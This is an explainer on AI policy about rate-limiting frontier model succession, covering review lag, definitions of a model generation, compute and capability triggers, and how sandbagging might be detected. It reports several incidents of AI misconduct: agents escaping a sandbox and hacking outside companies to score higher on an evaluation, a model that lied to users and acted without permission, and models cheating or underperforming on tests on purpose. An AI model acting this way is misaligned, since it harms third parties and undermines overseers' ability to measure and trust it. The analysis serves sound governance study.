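# Limiting how fast new frontier AI models may follow one another

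## What does it mean to limit the rate of AI model succession?

A limit on the rate of AI model succession is a rule that caps how many generations of frontier AI models may appear, or how much their abilities may grow, in a given period. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A generation is a model, or a group of models, that the rule counts as one step in the succession. The aim is to give people enough time to examine each model before the next one replaces it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, suggested limits of this kind in 2023. They became a prominent policy question in 2026, as leading developers handed more and more of the work of building new models to their existing ones.

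### The stages of a model's life

Developers build a model in stages, and a rule could impose a delay at the start of any of them. The first stage, and usually the largest, is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. It occupies many AI chips for weeks or months, and engineers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A regulator could require permission before pretraining starts, or cap the computation it may use. At that point there is no model to steal or misuse, but also none to test, so the reviewer can judge only a plan. Developers also save copies of a model as it trains, and a rule could require them to halt training if one of these copies shows an ability above a set level.

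Post-training comes next and turns a predictor of text into an assistant or an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools). It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A developer can post-train the same pretrained model several times, and each round may yield a better model. A rule that applied only to the start of pretraining would not cover these successors.

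Testing overlaps with both kinds of training. Developers, and sometimes outside assessors, measure what the model can do, including whether it can break into computer systems, and how it behaves. A rule could hold the model at this stage until the assessors finish.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use it. This stage gets little public attention but matters a great deal for succession, because a model in internal use can write code and run experiments for its successor. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that by June Anthropic's Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase. If the trend continued far enough, a model could design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic's *When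 AI builds itself* defines this as recursive self-improvement, and adds that the company has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable. A wait before internal deployment would slow this process, but a wait that applies only to public release would still let the developer use the withheld model to help develop the next one.

Release is the last point at which a rule can apply before outsiders get access to a model through a product, a paid interface or a download. A rule can still require a model's withdrawal after release, except where the developer has published the model's files and others have copied them.

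OpenAI addressed several of these points in its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which suggested independent review before training, and public standards for when to stop a training run, release a model or pull one from use. The list did not include internal deployment.

### Why review falls behind

Suppose reviewers need four months to examine a new model, and the developer finishes a successor every two months. The review of model A begins on 1 January. Model B arrives on 1 March, and model C arrives on 1 May, the day the review of A ends. However good the report on A is, it describes a model two steps behind the newest one, and the developer may already have used A to help build B, and B to help build C.

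More reviewers would solve only part of this. A single team completes three reviews a year while six models arrive, so the backlog grows. A second team stops the backlog from growing, but each report still comes two generations late because the lag depends on how long each review takes, not how many run at once. If a review takes R months and models arrive I months apart, about R/I successors appear during the review. The review ends before the first replacement arrives only if I is larger than R. This requires shorter reviews or longer intervals, and a rate limit can lengthen the intervals.

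The faster development goes, the more successors appear during a review. If a new model came out every month, a four-month review would span four successors. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment preparedness at OpenAI, wrote in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that at the current pace new models would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment "every couple of weeks". (Misalignment means that a model's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended.) At that rate, a four-month review would span about eight models, though Carroll may have been counting models from several companies.

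The example assumes that each review starts from nothing. If B closely resembles A, much of what reviewers learned about A will carry over, and a late report keeps some of its value. Findings are least likely to carry over when the successor has gained a new ability, which is also when a review matters most.

### How a rate limit differs from a pause, a ceiling and a test

A "slowdown", a "pause" and a "ban" are different rules, though people often use the words interchangeably. Applying each rule to the same imaginary developer shows how they differ. This developer has just finished generation 5 and can complete a new generation every two months.

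| Rule | Effect on the developer | Latest generation after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | New generation every two months | 11 |
| Rate limit of one generation per six months | Steady but slower succession | 7 |
| Six-month pause | No progress for six months, then full speed | 8 |
| Ceiling at the level of generation 6 | One more step, then none | 6 |
| Pre-release testing | Each model must pass before release | Up to 11 |

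A pause is a temporary rate limit of zero. When it ends, development returns to its old speed. In the second year, the developer that had paused would gain six generations, while the one under the rate limit would gain two. The table's assumptions are also favorable to the pause, since they exclude the possibility that the developer stockpiles chips or improves its methods in the meantime.

A rate limit differs from a ceiling, which bars development past a set level but lets developers reach that level at any speed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ceiling in 2025. As Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* records, its signatories want superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) prohibited until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build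 it safely. *Keep the Future Human*, a policy proposal, would instead set the ceiling in training computation. A rate limit sets no final level, so a developer can reach any capability under it with enough time.

Ordinary pre-release testing sets no fixed limit on the speed of succession or the level of capability. It checks whether a given model is safe enough, and if the model passes within a week, the next can follow a week later. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 for government power to block models on this basis, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The United States had a rough version of this that summer. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities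 similar. Those measures governed access to finished models but set no minimum interval before the next one.

Real proposals mix the types. A six-month halt on training anything above a named model, for example, is a ceiling with an expiry date.

### How the idea developed

OpenAI described an early version of the rate limit in its February 2023 essay, writing that at some point it might be important for the most advanced efforts "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models" (compute means computation). Three months later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed limiting the growth of capability instead. They suggested that developers might agree to keep growth in frontier capability "limited to a certain rate per year", backed by a new international organisation. Like the International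 Atomic Energy Agency, this body could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above some high threshold, while smaller projects would not need licences. They did not say what the yearly rate should be or how anyone would measure it. They rejected an outright stop because it would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

The best-known call for a pause came between those two texts, on 22 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted OpenAI's sentence about the growth of compute and replied: "We agree. That point is now." It then made a stricter demand, that all laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium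 if it could not be arranged quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 31,810 signatures.

By June 2026, Anthropic, a leading developer, was using similar language about itself. Scientific American quoted its argument that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

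On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI told Nolan that one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. A rule that took effect only at release would therefore not have covered that model.

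A week later, on 28 July, employees of competing AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

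The signatories, who attracted as much notice as the text, included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. An early copy of the statement carried 1,171 signatures, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), reproduced a first-day tally of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and DeepMind, or about 4 per cent of the three workforces as listed on LinkedIn. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate, and Musk's company xAI was conspicuously absent.

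Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the effort. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI's view that "at some point in the future" the world may need to pace AI's advance. The signatories themselves disagreed about what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Carroll, by contrast, could imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban. The statement is therefore good evidence that some people who build these models are alarmed, but not that they support any particular limit.

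In September, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face breach had persuaded him that a similar group of more capable agents could cause catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to twelve months. The second reason rests on his forecast rather than a measurement.

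Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing access like that of employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law prevents this. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows. Only the second step contains a rate limit in the strict sense, and the essay's summary of it gives no number. Amodei also insisted that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

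He thought the 2023 pause had made little sense because nobody could say how to use the extra time when models were still too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work (research on making models behave as intended) could greatly reduce the risk. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if researchers use it for work they could not have done as well earlier or later.

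Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Anthropic was preparing a possible stock-market listing at the time. In November, Amodei (2026) included speed limits in an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

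### The tools and the tests

Most of the concrete proposals fall into three families. A waiting period sets a minimum time before a developer may put a trained model to a specified use, such as internal deployment or release. Approval of each generation requires the developer to submit evidence and wait for a reviewer to accept it before taking the next step. A compute budget caps the computation a developer may use for a specified activity in a given period, which slows the work itself without anyone having to decide which model counts as new. Each tool must be hard to evade and possible to verify. A developer evades a limit if it obeys the wording but keeps its old speed, for instance by presenting a new generation as an update to the last. Verification requires that outsiders be able to establish whether the developer complied. A tool can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example,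 anyone can check the date of a public release, but a waiting period that ends on that date does little if the developer has been using the model in-house for months.

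## What counts as a new model generation?

OpenAI released six models with names beginning GPT-6 between early September and mid-November 2026, starting with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed within the month, and OpenAI then dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it did release GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of September (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 17 November, covers the other two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

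A rule that limits how often new generations may be released can't be enforced until someone defines a generation. If a rule had allowed one every six months, OpenAI would have complied if all the GPT-6 models count as one generation. If each version number counts as a generation, the models make up three, and if each model counts as one, they make up six, or seven with the cancelled model.

If the definition of a new generation is too narrow, a developer can make large advances without using a slot, but if it is too wide, customers have to wait months for a repair to a security flaw. The limit is meant to let review keep up, so a change should count as a new generation when the last review no longer describes the model in use. Arms-control negotiators had a similar dispute over what made a missile a "new type".

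### Five possible definitions

Let R be the last model that reviewers examined and M a later model from the same developer. M could count as a new generation if:

- M comes from a later pretraining run than R.
- M has at least k times the effective compute of R. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date, so twice the computation with methods twice as efficient makes a fourfold increase.
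- M scores at least d points higher than R on an agreed measure of capability.
- M is a "substantial modification" of R, by a standard that a law or the developer sets.
- M has a new product name.

Names are the easiest of these criteria to check, but a limit based on them can't restrain developers, who choose the names themselves. Names are also a poor guide to ability. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol share a version number and a system card, yet OpenAI judged that only Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

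A pretraining run is a clearer marker of a new generation because it has a start date, but it doesn't capture gains from post-training, which can be large. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a reasoning model made by applying reinforcement learning to its V3 base model. The model's score on a school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during this training.

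Effective compute is meant to capture better methods as well as bigger runs. Anthropic used it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The first version, from September 2023, called for a new evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and also every three months. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold threshold, for tests in areas relevant to risk, but replaced the three-month interval with a trigger based on six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to convert them into computation.

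Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 2026, dropped the multiple. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and adds an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those in the latest report. The policy therefore relies on a schedule and the company's own judgement instead of a number that outsiders could at least argue about.

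A capability test directly measures what reviewers care about, provided the test is reliable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests to make it harder to game.

### Where current law draws the line

The European Union, California and New York have all had to decide when a changed model counts as a new one, though for disclosure and risk management rather than to limit how fast models are released.

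The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and anything the original developer does to the model later, before or after release, belongs to the same model. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and merging several models' weights make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

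Companies that modify someone else's model face a different test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which the Commission expects to happen "only in exceptional circumstances". If they don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, they should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. Companies that exceed the threshold have obligations only for the modification.

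Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that the one-third test never applies to the original developer. If a model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and an outside company adds 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40 per cent, the result counts as a new model, but it would not if the original developer did the same work.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess its risks continuously throughout the lifecycle, so it gains little by describing a new version as the old model. Under a rate limit, it would gain a great deal, because it could post-train one base model for years without any of the new versions counting toward the limit.

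California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore cross the threshold during post-training. But the total determines only whether the law covers a model. Every later version of a covered model is also above the threshold, so the threshold can't distinguish one generation from the next.

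SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but it does not define "substantially modified". Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million set their own test, which they must explain in a published safety framework and follow. They can change the test, but if they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a test.

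Developers must publish a report only when a third party gets access to the model for purposes other than development or evaluation. A model that stays inside the company does not require this report, however much it differs from its predecessor. Large developers must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

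On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's RAISE Act that closely tracks the Californian law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same cumulative count of computation and also leaves large developers to determine what "substantially modified" means, although they must describe their approach "in detail". The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

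The sponsors of these laws evidently don't think the laws control the pace of development. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues urged frontier developers to immediately negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. They did not propose a unit for measuring the pace.

### Hard cases

The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra is a good test of any definition of a new generation. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help. But it misled users about its actions more than GPT-6 Astra did, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this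 might have been unsafe. OpenAI called off the public release, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company hopes to reuse the base model for future GPT-6 models.

Counting releases would have missed the more capable model that OpenAI had built. Counting pretraining runs would have included the base at most once, and nothing that OpenAI later made from it. If GPT-6.2 Astra was built from that base, for example, the two models would belong to one generation, although OpenAI considered only one of them fit for release.

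It is also unclear whether a cancelled model should use up a slot. If it does, a company that discovers a fault late in testing must either release a flawed model or wait for the next slot with no new model to sell, which seems a bad incentive. If it doesn't, the company can keep training until a model passes, and may have a stronger base to build on after each attempt. Counting a slot as used when a model first goes into use, including internal use, would avoid penalizing the cancellation itself, but the limit would still not account for the stronger base.

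Anthropic released one set of weights as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, so counting names would give two generations for one model. Capability tests could also give two different results if the safeguards block some of the tasks, so testers would need to switch the safeguards off.

Developers can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights, by improving the harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its working memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained that score with a harness that used OpenAI's memory-management features. The same model scored 62.7 per cent on the same day with the foundation's standard harness. A review that used only the standard harness would have badly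 underestimated what customers could do with the model.

The table below applies each definition to six cases, comparing each model with its immediate predecessor.

| Case | Should it count? | New pretraining run | Multiple of effective compute | Capability gain | Substantial modification | New name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model trained on an old base | Yes, if much more capable | No | Only if the estimate credits post-training gains | Yes | Depends on who decides | Usually |
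| One set of weights under two names (Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1) | Once | Once | Once | Once, with safeguards off | Unclear | Twice |
| Release cancelled, base trained further (GPT-6.1 Astra) | Yes, for each large gain | Base only | Yes, if the increase is large enough | Yes, if the gain is large enough | Not before release, under the state laws | Only later releases |
| Small model distilled from a reviewed larger one | No | Yes, if it has its own pretraining run | Depends on whether the larger model's computation counts | No | Unclear | Usually |
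| Weekly updates under one name | Yes, once they add up | No | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Better tools around unchanged weights | Yes, if the gain is large | No | No | Yes, if testers use the tools | Probably not | No |

A small model distilled from a reviewed one is usually cheaper and no more capable, so there is little reason to count it against the limit. But if the larger model was never reviewed, a model distilled from it could bring much of its ability into use while looking like a minor product. Comparing the distilled model with the last reviewed model, rather than with the unreviewed original, would reveal this.

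### Splitting an advance into small steps

All five definitions miss weekly updates, because each updated model differs little from the one before. Suppose a rule compares each model with its predecessor and requires review if effective compute has increased fourfold. A developer that takes three steps of 3.9 times each increases effective compute about 59-fold (3.9³ ≈ 59.3) without triggering a review. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule. A company that increases its model's effective compute by 20 per cent every week passes a fourfold total increase in the eighth week (1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3).

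The remedy is a cumulative test, in which regulators compare each update with the last reviewed model instead of the previous update. The developer with 3.9-fold steps then needs a review at its second step, when the total increase reaches 15.2-fold, and the developer with weekly updates needs one at its eighth. In general, n steps that each multiply effective compute by g trigger a review once gⁿ ≥ k. A smaller g allows more steps before a review, but not a larger total increase. Gains on a capability score add instead of multiplying, so with a threshold of five points, weekly gains of one point trigger a review in the fifth week.

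Anthropic's 2024 policy measured the fourfold increase from the last model that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. EU procedure contains a looser version of this approach. A developer can persuade the Commission that a model above the computation threshold does not pose systemic risk, but must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. The current facts are compared with those the Commission accepted, however many small changes came in between.

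The baseline for comparison should be the last model that passed review. If it were the last model reviewed, a developer could slightly alter a rejected model, and the new version might escape review because it differed so little from the rejected one. The comparison must also cover every model the developer has, including those in internal use. Otherwise, the developer could advance a second line of models while the reviewed line stood still.

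A cumulative test lets developers make small repairs at once, as long as the repairs together stay below the threshold. But it also lets a developer indefinitely keep its newest model just short of a full step ahead of the reviewed one. A regulator that wants review to stay close to the frontier therefore has to choose a small step and accept more frequent reviews.

### The definition that fails least

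The capability test, when used with a cumulative baseline, works best in the hard cases. Its result is the same whether an improvement came from pretraining, post-training or better tools, and renaming a model does not affect it. Effective compute is second best, because converting post-training gains into computation is partly guesswork and the measure leaves out new tools entirely.

The capability test also requires the most resources to run. Someone has to test unreleased models regularly, with the best available tools and with the safeguards off, which takes far more access than checking a launch announcement. An average score can hide a large gain in one dangerous area, such as hacking, so the rule would need separate thresholds for those areas. Measurement error would also cause disputes. If the threshold is five points and the score is uncertain by two, a model with a measured gain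 of four could be above or below the threshold.

Developers would also have a reason to make their models do badly on the test. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning a model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using AI auditors to check the company's research for signs that it trained models to do badly. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement rather than the result of a trial.

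Another weakness of using capability is that nobody can measure it before the model exists. Computation avoids this problem because, as the European Commission points out, developers allocate it in advance and can estimate the total before pretraining starts. A workable rule could therefore use both, counting a new generation when either capability has risen by a set amount since the last model that passed review or the developer begins a pretraining run above a set size. The second condition would sometimes waste a slot on a large run that produced nothing much better, but the regulator would hear about the largest steps before the developer took them.

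It may be possible to avoid counting generations. AI Futures Project suggests requirements on how companies divide their computation between uses, and also a rule that companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Such a rule would still have to define when a model finished training. If a developer fine-tunes a nine-month-old model today, it could count as nine months old or as new. Counting it as nine months old would allow a much-improved reasoning model on an old base to be used in AI research immediately. Counting it as new would bar a model from AI research for nine months after even a minor repair, unless the rule made an exception for small changes, which would need its own threshold.

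## Should computation, capability or risk trigger the limit?

A rate limit needs a trigger, a measurement that determines when a developer must stop and wait. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have relied on computation, because developers can calculate it before a model exists. Developers' own safety policies rely more on tests of what a model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed an intermediate option, a measure of how well a model predicts text. All of these are proxies for the harm a model might cause, and a rule could also use a direct estimate of that harm.

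### Computation

An engineer can estimate the size of a pretraining run from two numbers in its plan:

computation (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. For each token, each parameter used takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only those.

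Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶.

An inspector can check the total against the hardware. Twenty thousand chips, each with a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, would need about 35 days for this run. A developer that claimed to have trained a much smaller model would have to explain what the chips did for the rest of the time.

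The link between computation and ability is much looser, and algorithmic progress weakens it every year. If methods become three times as efficient each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. With a 6.5-fold yearly gain, it would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold.

The higher figure is roughly what one public contest achieved. According to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, contestants compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. But programmers can also cut the time by using the chips better, without reducing the number of operations. Tricks that help a tiny model may not help a large one, although one from the contest, the Muon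 optimizer, has since been used to train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

OpenAI's figures for the same period are very different. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examines how badly OpenAI's pretrained models predict a fixed set of code. The average error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. OpenAI may still have improved its methods in the slow years but used them to make models cheaper instead of reducing this error.

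The fast months also don't prove that methods suddenly improved. *gw's Shortform*, by the forum user gw (2026), points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Brockman described the model known as Spud, from about March, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary research and then used chips it had accumulated. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Pachocki, likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to automation. Raschka (2026) would like to see the same results plotted against training FLOP, as he writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Such a plot would help separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods. Without it, outsiders can't tell how quickly a fixed threshold is going out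 of date.

The formula also leaves out the computation used for reinforcement learning. California adds it to the total, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model much more, or much less, than one used for pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. These models made a one-time jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

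Distillation causes a similar error, because the smaller model's own training can stay below the threshold. Some gains need no further training, because a model often does better when it uses more computation on each answer. A model that generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 100 uses roughly a hundred times as much computation, but its training total doesn't change. This use would count toward a cap on a developer's total computation but not toward a threshold for training runs.

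### Tests of capability

Capability thresholds avoid these problems because they apply to the result. The broadest are composite indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combine many tests into one score. The usual method gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Statisticians then find the values that best fit all the known results, so they can compare two models that never took the same test.

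The formula also shows why tests become less useful as models improve. With a = 0.2, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A model five points better scores 73 per cent, and one ten points better scores 88 per cent. But a model 30 points above the difficulty already scores 99.8 per cent, and another five points of ability would add less than 0.2 percentage points to its score. The test is then saturated, and a rule that depended on it would miss further progress. Epoch can add harder tests to the index, but someone has to keep writing them. The size of a "point" also depends on the statistical model, so two five-point gains may not be equally important.

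METR uses a scale that is easier to interpret: how long the tasks a model can complete would take people. One task, which takes human programmers about eight hours, involves writing custom graphics-chip code for software that deals with trade executions. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete only tasks that took people about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that took around three hours, or 5,400 times as long. A rule could set the threshold at, say, 40 hours, a working week.

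But longer tasks take more time and money to prepare, because skilled people have to do them first for comparison. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test tasks are much tidier than real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, in which models succeed only on much shorter tasks, and argues that the gap is growing. If he is right, a limit based on METR's scale would apply too early. Basing the limit on real work instead would mean relying on the developers' own records.

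Dangerous-capability tests fit the purpose of a limit most closely. Testers check whether a model can, for example, break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. The tests can reveal a gain that a composite score hides, but testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities from OpenAI's next models, but he doesn't know what they will be and concedes that the company may not be testing for them.

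A threshold can also apply to the speed of AI progress instead of the level reached. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one from Anthropic's policy of July 2026. It requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and that AI's contribution be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who had read METR's report on the company, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

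The condition about the cause is especially hard to settle. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's index scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have had the same boost later, which would explain its faster rise without AI-written research. But the cause makes little difference to a limit meant to let reviewers keep up, because they fall behind just as quickly if the new models come from human ideas.

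All these tests come late, because by the time a finished model is ready for them, a thief could already steal it and the developer's own staff could already use it. Testing saved copies during training would give some warning, but an early copy hasn't had post-training, so its scores can badly understate what the finished model will do.

### Deliberate underperformance

If high test scores trigger the limit, a developer may want its model to do badly. A model might also underperform without being told to, if it recognizes a test and has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Either way, testers would record a lower capability than the model shows in use.

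METR looked for strategic underperformance in GPT-5 before OpenAI released the model in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI reviewer read the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote during the tests, which helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The reviewer also found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

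Both checks have limits. The checklist relies on the developer's honesty, and a binding limit would give the developer more reason to mislead. Reading the model's reasoning works only while that reasoning is legible and reflects what the model is doing. Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing alignment to degrade further, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested or trained. If so, capability tests will become less trustworthy as models approach the levels at which a limit would matter most.

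AI Futures Project suggests a fine-tuning check that does not depend on what a model writes about itself. A model that already has an ability should recover it after brief training on similar tasks, whereas one that lacks it should need much more training. In intermediate cases, auditors can't tell whether they uncovered the ability or taught it.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Pachocki's proposal would avoid much of this by measuring the model before post-training. He argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw them out. A measure of pretraining should therefore stay informative even as individual tests are replaced. OpenAI has for years used one such measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text outside its training data.

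To calculate it, engineers feed the model a text of N tokens. At each step they record p, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then calculate

log-perplexity: L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^L

Suppose each word in Raschka's example sentence, "I really like chocolate", is one token. If the model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2, then L = (2.30 + 0.69 + 1.61) / 3 ≈ 1.54, and the perplexity is about 4.6. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely words.

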